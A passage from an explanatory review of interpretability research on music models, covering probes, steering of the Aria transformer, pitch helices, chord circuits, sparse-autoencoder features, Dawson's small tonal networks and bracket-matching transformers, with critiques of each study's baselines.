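The results for chord progressions and time signatures are more interesting, because Jukebox beat the acoustic measurements by 10 and 17 percentage points. Six of the ten major-key progressions contain the same four chords (I, IV, V and vi) in different orders, so telling them apart requires some information about order. A record of which chord followed which would be enough, and the probe may not have needed even that. Each progression occurs in every key on all 92 instruments, so unless Wei and colleagues kept whole keys out of the training data, the probe would have been trained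 on versions of nearly every test clip played on dozens of other instruments.

The researchers set a harder test for tempo by training the probe on the middle 70% of tempos and testing it on faster and slower ones, so it could not have memorised the answers. They did not compare the models with untrained networks.

### Which layers carry which label

Wei and colleagues found that probes generally did better on deeper layers, with a slight drop near the final layer. Later work suggests that this pattern depends on how the model was trained and what the probe is trained to detect. In *What Makes a Good Layer?*, Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of 12 audio models on 15 tasks. The models fall into three groups. Masked models learn to fill in hidden stretches of music, autoregressive models learn to predict what comes next, and contrastive models learn to match related inputs,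 such as two partial views of the same track.

In the masked models, pitch, key and chords were easiest to read about 30% of the way through the network, genre and mood at about 53%, and beats at about 64%. In the autoregressive models, which include MusicGen, key and chords were easiest to read in the deepest layers. A claim that networks work out harmony before rhythm would therefore hold only for some training methods. Kanatas and colleagues warn that these averages are fragile and don't identify the best layer in any particular model.

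They introduced a test of tonal information that needs no key labels. If someone transposes a recording up by k semitones, its key should move by k semitones too. A linear probe assigns each clip an angle on the circle of fifths, which arranges the twelve keynotes so that neighbours are seven semitones apart. For a transposed copy, the angle should change by

−2π × 7k / 12

which is 210 degrees for one semitone. Across a model's layers, the better the angles obeyed this rule, the better probes tended to do on pitch, key and chords, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Standard measures of a layer's geometry had no consistent relationship with these tasks.

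This test is more demanding than naming a key, because relations between the hidden states have to match relations between keys. But a layer that held only a count of pitch classes could still pass perfectly, because moving a piece up by a semitone moves each of the twelve chroma values along by one place. Kanatas and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and it doesn't establish whether the models use this information.

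### Changing one note before a cadence

A cadence is the progression that closes a phrase, most often V–I. In *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*, Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) studied how Aria, a transformer trained on symbolic music, completes cadences in Bach's chorales. They combined behavioural tests, probes and interventions, the three methods that researchers use on language models.

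The researchers cut each chorale off at the end of the V chord, which is G–B–D in C major. They then made a second version of each opening by lowering the chord's middle note by a semitone, which gives a minor chord (G–B♭–D in C major), and left everything else unchanged. This produced 184 pairs of openings from chorales in major keys and 91 from chorales in minor keys. Aria continued each opening three times.

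In the major chorales, Aria resolved to I in 87.5% of the original versions but only 51.4% of the edited ones. Many of the other continuations went to vi, which is A minor in C major. In the minor chorales, resolutions to the minor tonic also fell substantially, from about 60%. Aria's continuation therefore depends on that single note. A table of chord-to-chord transitions could produce the same effect if it had separate rows for G major and G minor, so the change doesn't show that Aria relates the chord to a key.

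The researchers then used interchange interventions to find where in the network the note has its effect. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the original opening with the one from the edited opening, and scored only the first note that followed. If the original leads to C–E–G and the edited version to A–C–E, an A counts as a success and a G as a failure. C and E don't count because they belong to both chords.

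Swaps in layers 0 to 5 had little effect, but from around layer 6 the effect grew through the later layers. Silberschein and colleagues conclude that harmonic computation develops progressively from the middle layers onward.

But some of this pattern would appear whatever Aria had computed. Swapping a whole state in the last layers is bound to have a large effect, as it would in a language model. Early swaps may have failed because information about the altered pitch had not yet reached the swapped position. Aria encodes each note as a pitch, an onset and a duration, so the last token before the continuation is not the altered pitch, and attention has to bring that information forward from an earlier position. The rise at layer 6 may just mark when the information arrives, and a single bit distinguishing B from B♭ would be enough to produce that rise.

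### Mode and key

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,176 states, taken from the last token of each bar, to find out what else the states encode. One set of probes predicted the chorale's mode (major or minor). Accuracy rose from about 50% in the early layers to a peak of 82.1% around layers 8 and 9. Another set predicted which of 18 keys the chorale was in. Its accuracy stayed low until about layer 10, then climbed to 65.5% by layer 15, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

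Silberschein and colleagues note that the classes might be imbalanced, so that always guessing the most common one would do better than chance. Their cadences come from about twice as many major chorales as minor ones. If the bars had the same proportions, always answering "major" would score 67%. But the early probes scored only about 50%, which suggests that the imbalance in mode was smaller.

They interpret the order as a hierarchy of processing, in which Aria determines the mode before the specific key. But the mode probes may detect something more local, such as the types of the last few chords. Minor chorales contain more minor chords, so those chord types would predict the mode fairly well even if Aria never classified the piece as a whole.

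The steering experiments help to distinguish these readings. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the network is generating. The researchers took the probe's weights for two classes, w₁ and w₂, and built the vector from their difference:

v = s × (w₁ − w₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

Here s is the average length of a hidden state in that layer. They then replaced each state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They steered major chorales towards the relative minor, which has the same key signature but a different keynote, and the parallel minor, which keeps the keynote. For C major, these are A minor and C minor.

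| Direction added | Layers | α | Where the cadences went |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% to I |
| Towards the relative minor | 11–15 | 0.15 | 32% to vi, the relative minor's own tonic |
| Towards the parallel minor | 11–15 | 0.10 | 57% to i, the parallel minor's own tonic |
| From major to minor mode | 5–10 | 0.25 | Resolutions to I fell from 110 to 58, and the rest scattered |

The key directions are the study's best evidence that Aria uses the information the probes detect. Adding each one moved cadences to the chord that its target key predicts, and the two targets were different. If adding a vector merely disturbed the network, the cadences should have scattered, as they did with mode steering. The scattering under mode steering also fits the suspicion that the mode probe had found a by-product of harmony that plays only a limited part in choosing the next chord.

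The percentages are best cases, because the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported the one with the largest harmonic effect. They do not report steering with random vectors or towards unrelated keys. To check that the music remained well formed, they measured its distance from Bach's chorales. Unsteered continuations scored 80, those steered towards the relative minor scored 85, and those steered towards the parallel minor scored 107. Bach's own fugues score 196, so the steered music stayed fairly close to the chorale style.

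### Does Aria's geometry mirror music theory?

Most of the key probe's mistakes were between relative keys, such as F major and D minor. It distinguished parallel keys better. Silberschein and colleagues conclude that Aria's hidden states place relative keys closer together than parallel keys, and that this geometry matches music theory.

To support this, they trained two more probes. One predicted only the key signature, which merges the 18 keys into nine relative pairs, and its peak accuracy was 83.4%. The other predicted only the keynote, which leaves 12 classes, and it reached 65.3%, no better than the original 65.5%.

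Some improvement was inevitable, because naming one of nine classes is easier than naming one of 18. The original probe was wrong 34.5% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly over the 17 wrong keys, merging the keys into arbitrary pairs would have turned one error in 17 into a correct answer and raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by almost 18 points, so about half of the errors were probably between relative keys. The comparison with the other grouping is slightly uneven, because going from 18 keys to 12 keynotes merges only six pairs, but the confusion between relative keys still looks real.

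Their cause is less clear. Relative keys use nearly the same notes, so a network that only kept a running count of pitch classes would also confuse these keys. The next table shows how many of C major's seven notes appear in each key, using the natural form of the minor keys.

| Key | Relation to C major | Notes shared |
|---|---|---|
| A minor | Relative minor | 7 |
| G major | A fifth above | 6 |
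| C minor | Parallel minor | 4 |
| F♯ major | Most distant | 2 |

Relative keys would still differ in their note counts. Pieces in A minor use A and E more often than pieces in C major, and they often raise G to G♯. A well-known key-finding method by Carol Krumhansl and Mark Schmuckler uses such differences by adding up how long each pitch class sounds and picking the key whose typical profile fits best. A probe reading a rough count of this kind should get many keys right and make most of its errors between relative keys, as the Aria probes did.

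Silberschein and colleagues report no baseline using pitch counts or an untrained network. Either would take little compute. If a probe given only the pitch classes heard so far reached 65% and made the same mistakes, the geometry would show that Aria keeps track of which notes have sounded. If the probe scored much lower, Aria's states would have to contain more information, such as which note is the keynote.

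Whether a network "mirrors music theory" also depends on which theory is meant. Gottfried Weber's nineteenth-century chart of keys places C major between A minor and C minor, close to both. In Aria's states, a major key is close to its relative minor (A minor for C major) but not to its parallel minor (C minor), as one would predict from counting shared notes.

The steering results give the rich reading some support. Steering towards the parallel minor could work by switching the set of notes, since C minor replaces E with E♭. But steering towards the relative minor also raised the share of cadences that ended on A minor, even though A minor has the same seven notes as C major, or nearly so. The vector must therefore have changed the weight given to particular notes or chords within that set, which is closer to what musicians mean by a change of key. However, a count of how often each note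 occurs might still be enough to explain this result.

The researchers use the same geometry to explain why relative-minor steering has a weaker effect. Aria barely separates the two keys, so pushing a state from one to the other should produce a less decisive change. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that changing layer 12 alone was enough to move 76 of 118 cadences towards the parallel minor, whereas relative-minor steering needed all five layers.

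### A helix of pitches

Psychologists have long described pitch with two dimensions. Notes get higher from left to right on a piano, but they also repeat, so every C sounds similar to every other C. In 1982, Roger Shepard combined the two in a helix that makes one turn per octave, with each C directly above the last. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026), Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues looked for this helix in Jukebox and MusicGen.

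They played the models 36 single notes, covering three octaves, on each of SynTheory's 92 instruments. For every layer, they averaged the hidden states over time and reduced them to the five directions in which they varied most. They then took each possible set of three directions and fitted a helix to the 36 points. For note number p, the fitted position is

y(p) = h(p) c + r(p) (cos θ(p) u + sin θ(p) v)

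The vector c is the helix's axis, h is the height along it, r is the radius, and u and v span the plane of rotation. Height, radius and the angle θ all change steadily with p. The helicality score is 1 divided by the mean squared distance between the points and the fitted curve. Each instrument's score is its highest across all layers and sets of directions.

In Jukebox, the scores ran from 0.81 for the ocarina to 9.41 for the Hammond organ, with an average of 2.28. The average for MusicGen was 1.16. Random points in three dimensions scored 0.37. Every instrument scored higher than the random points in both models, so Yagi and colleagues conclude that both embed pitch in a helix.

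Random points are a very easy baseline to beat because they have no order. A smooth curve that rose with pitch would probably fit a helix better than they do. The researchers also tested 137 artificial sounds with chosen overtones, and the lowest scores they list for Jukebox, around 0.58, are still above 0.37. A pure tone, which has no overtones, scored 0.62. By the criterion they used for the instruments, it would also have a helix, but they describe such tones as failing to form one.

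A high score can also come from a shape other than Shepard's helix. The fitting procedure allowed between one and three turns per octave, and the electric guitar's best fit had two. With two turns, C lies directly below F♯, although listeners do not hear them as the same note in different registers.

The results with artificial sounds also suggest that the better helices come from physical similarity in the input between notes an octave apart. Scores rose when a note contained overtones at two, four and eight times its basic frequency, and fell when it contained overtones at three, five, six or seven times. If every note consists of its basic frequency and the overtones at two, four and eight times, the C below middle C contains about 131, 262, 523 and 1,047 hertz, and middle C contains about 262, 523, 1,047 and 2,093. They share three of their four frequencies, while the C and the C♯ next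 to it share none. A network that preserved the similarity between octaves could produce the helix without having learned anything about them.

Two findings support a richer reading. Helicality peaked in the deeper layers of Jukebox, and the instruments ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.59, although shared acoustics could explain that similarity. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix originates in the transformer or in the earlier representations that feed it. Running the same analysis on the codec's output and on an untrained transformer would help answer this.

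### Predicting the last chord

Other researchers have traced how information about chords moves through a network. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. *Music Circuit* (2026) describes circuits in music models as largely unexplored. In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) searched for them in ChatMusician and MuPT, two models that read and write music as text.

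Their task uses passages that begin on I and end V–I, including the I–ii–V–I progression used earlier to compare a tree with a table of transitions. For that progression in A major, the models receive the chord names A, Bm and E and have to predict A. For each of 963 passages from folk tunes, the researchers started at the final position and repeatedly added the strongest attention connection leading into the part of the network selected so far. They then set the selected connections to zero. ChatMusician then failed on 83% of the passages it had originally got right, and MuPT failed on 88%. Removing the same number of random connections changed almost nothing.

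The random comparison is easier to pass than it looks, because the selected connections are stronger than average. They made up only 1.7% of all connections in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT, but kept about 25% and 30% of the total weight that the method assigns to contributions. Removing strong connections should do more damage than removing weak ones, whatever information they carry.

When Yu and Xia removed equal numbers of different kinds of connections within the circuit, those between the characters of a single chord name mattered most in both models. The models therefore seem to rely on the written chord names. In four-part chorales, removing MuPT's connections from the bass line did less damage than removing random ones. A human analyst would often look to the bass for a chord's root, but here the text already names it.

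The models also have an easier way to find the correct root than following the harmony. They can copy it from the line at the start of the text that states the key, such as K:A. Even without that line, a model that had inferred the key would need only the rule that a I chord usually follows a V chord. In the tree, the closing I connects to the opening I as well as to V. Yu and Xia grouped all connections between different chord names together, so their results don't show whether the opening I has a special role.

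### Has anyone found a tree?

Attention weights offer some indirect evidence about relations between notes. *Multitrack Music Transformer* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured which earlier notes its model attended to in 100 test pieces, compared with uniform attention. In its last attention layer, the model attended more to notes at consonant intervals, such as fourths, fifths and octaves, and several heads attended more to notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats back.

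These patterns are relations between pairs of notes. A head that attended to the same beat in earlier four-beat bars would produce the second pattern without representing larger units. If the model represented a metrical hierarchy, one might expect a distance of 16 beats to matter differently from 12, because 16 beats span a complete group of four bars. Attention weights alone also don't show how much a note affects the output.

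No preprint appears to report recovering a time-span, prolongational or harmonic tree from the hidden states of a network trained only to predict or generate music, which would be the musical counterpart to the structural probe's results on sentences. A journal article may report such a result, but none of the studies above attempts it.

Networks can learn to produce such trees when they are trained on examples. In *Predicting Music Hierarchies With a Graph-Based Neural Decoder*, Foscarin, Harasim and Widmer (2023) trained a transformer on trees drawn by human analysts, 296 for melodies and 150 for jazz chord sequences. The transformer predicted which other note or chord each one depends on. On pieces left out of training, it was correct for 79.2% of the chords but only 57.9% of the notes. In melodies, it often connected the right two notes but reversed which one depends on the other. Jiang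 and colleagues list earlier programs with similar aims, from rule-based systems for finding metre to a neural network that predicts where the rules of the generative theory apply.

Foscarin and colleagues' results show that a sequence of notes or chords contains much of the information needed to predict an analyst's tree. They are not evidence that a network trained only to predict the next note forms such a tree. The melody parser also received each note's metrical strength as input, and in a simple bar such as the opening of "Frère Jacques", metrical strength alone can determine most of the time-span tree.

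Researchers could use the same annotated trees to test this directly, by training a structural probe on Aria's hidden states for the 296 melodies and comparing it with probes that receive only metrical strength and pitch-class counts. A low score would be hard to interpret, because there are far fewer annotated melodies than annotated sentences and the analyses are open to dispute. But no one has run such a test yet, so evidence for trees in music models is lacking mostly because researchers have looked for other kinds of structure.

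## Can a network handle music without the categories of music theory?

Researchers can't use probes for chords and keys to find out whether a network handles music with categories of its own. They need methods that assume less about what they will find. The earliest work on musical trees in networks assumed a lot, because the researchers supplied the trees themselves.

### A melody compressed into one list of numbers

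Large, Palmer and Pollack (1991), in *A Connectionist Model of Intermediate Representations for Musical Structure*, trained a network to store the time-span trees of nursery tunes. They used a recursive auto-associative memory, which Pollack had introduced to encode trees of different sizes as lists of numbers of one fixed length. A compressor combines several lists into a single list of the same length as each of them, and a reconstructor produces copies of the original lists from it. Training adjusts both parts until the copies resemble the originals.

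The first bar of "Frère Jacques", grouped as [[C D] [E C]], would take three steps:

1. Compress C and D into R₁.
2. Compress E and C into R₂.
3. Compress R₁ and R₂ into R₃, which stands for the whole bar.

To recover the melody, the reconstructor splits R₃ into approximate copies of R₁ and R₂, then splits each of those into two notes.

In the actual network, each list had 23 numbers. Seven gave the note of the scale, three gave the local harmony (I, IV or V), and one marked whether a note began at that point. The other twelve were spare capacity. Large and colleagues stopped training before the network had memorised the tunes, so its reconstructions were imperfect. They used these imperfections to measure each note's importance, counting a note as important if the reconstructor recovered it with a strong signal.

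The researchers tested the network on "Hush Little Baby", which was unlike any tune in the training set. A professional pianist improvised five variations on it, and the researchers counted how many of the five kept each original pitch. They assumed that improvisers keep the important notes and change the others. The notes kept in at least four variations formed a skeleton of the melody. The notes that the network recovered with a signal above 0.66 formed a similar skeleton, but with more notes. When the researchers instead took the strongest note in each time-span, the result was close to what Lerdahl and Jackendoff's theory predicts. *Reduced Memory Representations for Music* (1995) later reported the same kind of agreement with several pianists.

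The researchers divided every tune, including the test tune, into nested time-spans before giving it to the network, so these results don't show that a network can discover a tree. The sentence networks whose connections followed a correct syntax tree had the same limitation. But the researchers did not tell the network which note in each span was most important, so the agreement on that point is a real result.

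The agreement may still have a simple cause. The input specified the local harmony, which helps identify the notes in the chord. Depth in the tree could also matter. In a group such as [[a b] c], a and b go through the compressor twice and c only once, so a and b should be harder to recover even if they are just as important. Quick notes, which are often decorative, sit deeper in these trees than notes that last a whole beat. Training the same network on deliberately wrong groupings would show how much of the agreement depends on the correct tree.

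### Notes that a network treats as the same

The psychologist Michael Dawson instead gave his networks no trees and examined what they had learned. *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* (Dawson, 2018) starts with the film *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, in which humans and aliens improvise together. Dawson asks whether the aliens must share our music theory to play the same notes, or could produce them using a different theory.

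He trained very small networks on tasks with answers that Western theory defines, such as naming the keynote of a scale or the type of a chord. Most had twelve inputs, one for each pitch class. He then studied the weights, the strengths of the connections, one by one. A hidden unit in such a network adds up the weights of the notes that are present:

net = Σ wₚ xₚ

Here xₚ is 1 if pitch class p is present and 0 if not, and wₚ is the weight of its connection to the unit. In several units of the chord networks, notes a major third (four semitones) apart had the same weight. Dawson calls each group of such notes, for example C, E and G♯, a strange circle.

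If C, E and G♯ all have a weight of 0.8, each of them alone gives the unit a total of 0.8, so the unit's response can't show which of the three was played. A researcher who tested the unit with only C and F would see it respond to C every time, and could easily label it a C detector.

Another unit might give equal weights to notes a minor third apart, such as C, E♭, F♯ and A. Only C belongs to both groups, so a probe that read both units could identify it, although neither unit has a category for C. Dawson found this kind of coding in a network that identified keys. Each hidden unit responded to many keys, and the right answer was the one key that fitted all the responses.

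These groups can also be enough to tell chord types apart. Circle 1 is C–E–G♯, circle 2 is C♯–F–A, circle 3 is D–F♯–A♯ and circle 4 is E♭–G–B.

| Chord | Notes | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| C major | C, E, G | 1, 1, 4 |
| E major | E, G♯, B | 1, 1, 4 |
| C minor | C, E♭, G | 1, 4, 4 |
| C diminished | C, E♭, G♭ | 1, 4, 3 |
| C augmented | C, E, G♯ | 1, 1, 1 |

C major and E major look identical in this scheme, but that doesn't matter when the task is to name a chord's type and not its root. Each type has its own pattern on every root, so a network could classify every type with four categories of note instead of twelve.

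Dawson's explanation is that notes from the same strange circle rarely occur together in the chords. That can't be right for the circles of major thirds, since every C major chord contains both C and E. Judging by the table, a better explanation is that the number of notes from each circle differs between types of chord.

Music theory was also a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for the networks. Dawson expected telling major scales from minor ones to be easier than naming a scale's keynote, because theory defines the two kinds of scale by fixed patterns of intervals. But a network could learn to name the keynote without hidden units, while telling major from minor required them. A network with no hidden units also learned to continue the ii–V–I progression. According to *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, the network's weights reflect the probabilities of particular notes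 in the next chord. The network is therefore close to a table of chord transitions and uses no tree to complete the progression.

The networks could form their own categories only between the input and the output. Dawson encoded the notes as twelve pitch classes, which treats a low C and a high C as the same note, and he took the correct answers from music theory. The experiments therefore show that a network can reproduce the judgements of music theory without the theory's usual categories, but not what it would do with music if it had not been trained on those tasks.

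### Weights that follow a wave

Two years later, Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*, offered a more general description. If we number the pitch classes from 0 for C to 11 for B, the weights of most hidden units roughly follow a single cosine wave:

wₚ ≈ a cos(2πkp/12 − φ)

The number a sets the wave's height, and φ sets its starting point. The frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 6, is how many times the wave repeats within an octave. Music theorists call the six possibilities Fourier phase spaces and use them to analyse chords and scales.

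| k | Semitones before the wave repeats | Notes that must share C's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | F♯ |
| 3 | 4 | E, G♯ |
| 4 | 3 | E♭, F♯, A |
| 6 | 2 | D, E, F♯, G♯, A♯ |

The strange circles are therefore waves of different frequencies. The formula also explains another pattern in the 2018 networks, in which notes six semitones apart had equal and opposite weights. This happens whenever k is odd. With k = 3, both patterns should appear in the same unit, and Dawson's book reports both in the same two units of a chord network.

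Dawson and colleagues trained 60 networks, 20 on each of three tasks: measuring intervals, classifying scales and classifying chords. They fitted all six waves to the weights of each of the 240 hidden units. The correlation averaged 0.91 with the best-fitting wave and 0.28 with the second best.

This contrast is partly built into the method. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a unit that closely matches one can't closely match another. Random weights are a better comparison. If all twelve weights came independently from a bell curve, the best of the six correlations would average about 0.65 and the second best about 0.5. The trained networks show a much larger gap, so the waves are a real regularity.

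Dawson and colleagues find the result surprising because nothing in the training procedure refers to Fourier analysis. The tasks may explain it. Each training set contains its chords, scales or intervals on all twelve starting notes, so moving every note up by a semitone leaves the task unchanged. Cosine waves are the standard building blocks for any problem with this circular symmetry, musical or not. The researchers' choice to use twelve pitch classes and include every transposition may therefore have made waves likely before training began. Dawson and colleagues leave open whether waves would also appear with other kinds of hidden unit or other ways of encoding the notes.

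The Fourier description is also a theorist's description, and it did best of six candidates that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Its advantage over saying that a unit "detects major thirds" is that three numbers (a, k and φ) predict all twelve weights. It would also be easy to test by replacing each unit's weights with the fitted wave and checking whether the network still gives the right answers, but the paper doesn't report this test.

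### Features found without labels

A large music model has too many weights to study one by one. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) examined two MusicGen models in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. Each hidden state in the larger model has 2,048 numbers, and most of them probably take part in many unrelated things. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few items in a long list of features.

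For a hidden state x, it computes

z = TopK(ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ))

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The first line gives every feature a strength, sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the K largest. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's fixed vector by its strength and adds the results. Training uses no labels and makes the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. The largest version had 65,536 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once. Because so few can be active, each feature has to be useful by itself, and researchers hope it will correspond to something a person can recognise.

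Singh and colleagues ran about 160,000 clips through the models, most of them around ten seconds long. They kept the features that were active in 1% to 25% of the clips set aside for validation, which left 4,697 features across all their autoencoders. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others were recognisable but had no standard name, such as one that responded to assorted electronic beeps and another that responded to a single instrument holding a single note.

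To find out what a feature responds to, someone has to listen to the clips that activate it most and describe what they have in common. Singh and colleagues estimate that this would take about 18 hours of listening for one autoencoder, so they automated it. Google's Gemini model received each feature's top ten clips and proposed labels. Existing audio classifiers proposed others, and another model scored how well each label matched the sound. Eighty people then chose the best label for a sample of features. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' labels and 3.19 for Gemini's.

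Researchers bring human categories back as soon as they name the features. The classifiers can choose only from a fixed list of tags, and people's confidence in the best available label doesn't show that it is right. MusicGen also takes written prompts, so its training had already linked sounds to the words people use for them. A feature for "hardstyle techno" may partly reflect those words.

The results include hardly any features for harmony, possibly because the researchers discarded features that were active at some point in more than a quarter of the clips. A feature for the V chord of whatever key the music is in would probably be that common.

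They also tested whether the features affect the music, by steering MusicGen with the features' vectors. Only 268 of 1,071 features made the output more similar to the clips that had activated them. In a listening test with the 50 most successful features, people matched the target clip to the steered version 66 times out of 100. They chose the unsteered version 17 times and a version steered in a random direction 17 times. This suggests that some features control what they seem to describe, but the listening test doesn't show whether a typical feature does.

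### Families of transposed features

A list of separate features doesn't show how they are related. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, look for relations directly. They use the fact that moving every note of a C major chord up a semitone gives C♯ major, and that twelve such steps lead back to C major. They call a family linked in this way an orbit, and they look for orbits before they know what any of the members mean.

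They shifted the pitch of each recording to get three versions a semitone apart, and ran them through MuQ and MusicFM, two models trained on recordings without labels. Each version had its own sparse autoencoder, but all three autoencoders had to activate the same numbered features at the same moment. This encourages feature 40 in one autoencoder, for example, to represent whatever feature 40 represents in the next, shifted by a semitone.

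Suppose feature 40 in the middle autoencoder responds to C major. Feature 40 in the upper one should respond to C♯ major. If the upper feature 40's vector is most similar to that of feature 87 in the middle autoencoder, feature 87 probably responds to C♯ major too, so the method links 40 to 87. The full version also checks the link against the lower autoencoder. Repeating this from 87 gives a chain of features. Some chains stop, and others return to their starting feature and form a ring. Once a person has identified one feature in a ring of twelve, the labels for the other eleven follow.

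Both models had a ring of twelve for major chords and another for minor chords. On a collection of Chinese pop songs, with the chord boundaries given, MuQ's rings identified the right chord 79% of the time, compared with 81% for a probe trained on chord labels. The method does not require a chain to close after twelve steps, so the rings are evidence that the models represent the same chord in different octaves similarly. Similar overtones could also produce the rings, as they may have produced the helix of pitches.

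MuQ also had a more surprising ring, in which each feature responded to the IV chord, or subdominant, of a different major key. In a piece in B♭ major, for example, one feature responded to E♭ chords. Lin and Xia found no such ring for I or V, although most textbooks would treat those chords as more important to a key.

Lin and Xia interpret the ring as an encoding of key, but the model could also produce it from less information. In C major, the major chords are C, F and G. F, the IV chord, is the only one whose root has no note of the scale a fifth below it, because that note would be B♭. A model could therefore single out F by combining the current chord with a record of which notes have sounded recently. In minor keys, the ring follows the relative major, as a record of recent notes would also predict, because the two keys have nearly the same notes. A human listener would easily recognise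 the key from a plain scale, but when Lin and Xia played the model plain scales, they found no sign that it had done so. The ring responded when a IV chord arrived.

Probes could find the I and V chords of the key in the same hidden states, though less clearly than IV. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes had assembled this information from other features. To show that this is possible, they scored each key with a fixed formula. For a major key it is

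score = M₀ + 0.4M₅ + 0.4M₇ + 0.1 max(m₂, m₉)

M and m are the average strengths of the major and minor chord features, and the subscripts are semitones above the keynote, so M₀, M₅ and M₇ stand for I, IV and V. On one large collection, this formula found the right key for 64.1% of songs, almost as many as a program designed to find keys (64.9%). A probe's success at identifying key therefore doesn't have to mean that the model has a separate feature for it. But the formula averages over 30 seconds of music, while the probes read one moment at a time, so the probes may have worked differently. An autoencoder can also miss information that makes up only a small part of a hidden state, even if the model relies on it. Lin and Xia didn't alter any features to see what the model uses.

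Their method needs far fewer labels than a probe, but it still relies on some music theory. They shifted the recordings by a semitone, a Western unit equal to a twelfth of an octave, and acknowledge that this may be why the rings have twelve members. They also used a probe trained on chord labels to choose which saved version of each autoencoder to keep. The labels didn't affect the autoencoders' training, but this choice favoured versions with good chord features. When a ring was incomplete, the researchers allowed each feature up to ten links in each direction and looked for a nearly closed ring, which makes an expected ring easier to find. They found the same three rings after training on different recordings and from different random seeds, so the rings are not the result of a lucky run. It would help to know whether the method also finds chord rings in an untrained model or in chroma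 features.

Even a perfect ring would be a different kind of structure from a tree. The ring relates types of chord, such as C major and C♯ major, wherever they occur, while a harmonic tree relates particular chords within one piece. Lin and Xia's features describe single moments, 25 per second, and don't show how the models combine those moments over time.

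## What do the methods find when the true structure is known?

Researchers can write the rules that generate a network's training sequences, then compare those rules with any structure that a probe or an attention pattern suggests. They can't check a ring of features against a pop song this way, because nobody can look up the song's correct description. Knowing the rules doesn't show how the network predicts the sequences, though, so researchers still need evidence about the network itself.

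### Fifteen stacks or fifteen states

Balanced brackets, which researchers also used to prepare networks for learning Spanish, are among the simplest nested sequences. Suppose there are two types, round and curly, and at most three can be open at once. A program can check such a string with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top and removes the top one when a matching closing bracket arrives. The stack can be empty or hold one, two or three brackets, each of either type, so the number of possible stacks is

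1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15

A machine with no stack can therefore do the same job with 15 numbered states and a table of which state follows which. If the empty stack is state 1 and the others follow in order of length, the two machines run like this:

| String so far | Stack | State | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 2 | `)` |
| `({` | `({` | 5 | `}` |
| `({(` | `({(` | 10 | `)` |
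| `({()` | `({` | 5 | `}` |
| `({()}` | `(` | 2 | `)` |

Both machines accept the same strings, so no behavioural test within the depth limit can tell them apart. An ordinary probe might not either. In a network with 15 units, one for each state, a linear probe could detect whether the second bracket in the stack is round by adding up units 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 13. It would always be right, although no part of the network represents the second bracket. Training the probe on some stacks and testing it on others would reveal the difference, because the probe would have learned nothing about units that were never active during training.

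As in the birdsong example, the machine without a stack grows quickly as the nesting gets deeper. With two types of bracket and up to ten open at once, it would need 2,047 states.

### A stack that attention does not show

In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported attention heads that attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, which is the top of the stack. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers generally handle brackets this way. They used strings with two types of bracket and up to four open at once, which gives 31 possible stacks. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time.

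Most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they varied a great deal between random seeds. Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two patterns by adding up the squared differences between their attention weights. Across 40 seeds, the average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

They also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate these strings with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. When they fixed the attention this way and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was above 99%. This can work because matched brackets cancel out. Suppose each opening bracket adds a vector v for its type and depth, and its partner adds −v. After `({()`, the total is

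v(round, 1) + v(curly, 2) + v(round, 3) − v(round, 3) = v(round, 1) + v(curly, 2)

The brackets that remain are exactly the contents of the stack, and the rest of the network only has to find the deepest one. Such a network would have a stack in its hidden states but no trace of it in its attention. The claim that transformers solve brackets with stack-like attention therefore attributed too much structure to them, but the attention patterns don't show that they have no stack.

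Attention can also suggest structure unrelated to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its attention went mainly to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying. The network could copy without attention because the layer also passes the current token's state forward.

The trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had not found the correct parsing algorithm. They then penalised a network during training if its predictions changed when they put matched brackets in front of a string. The network got better at cancelling matched brackets and more accurate on long strings. This is better evidence for the role of cancellation than any attention pattern, because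 the researchers changed cancellation and saw the effect on accuracy.

### Trees in long strings of digits

In some grammars, a program can't group symbols as it goes, as it can with brackets, because the right grouping only becomes clear later in the string. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used context-free grammars with this property. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others, whatever surrounds it. The hardest grammars had seven levels, with three symbols at every level below the root. Each symbol became two or three symbols on the next level, and the last level was a string of up to 729 digits, each 1, 2 or 3. In one grammar, the digits 3 3 1 can form a single symbol, or 3 3 can form one symbol and 1 begin the next.

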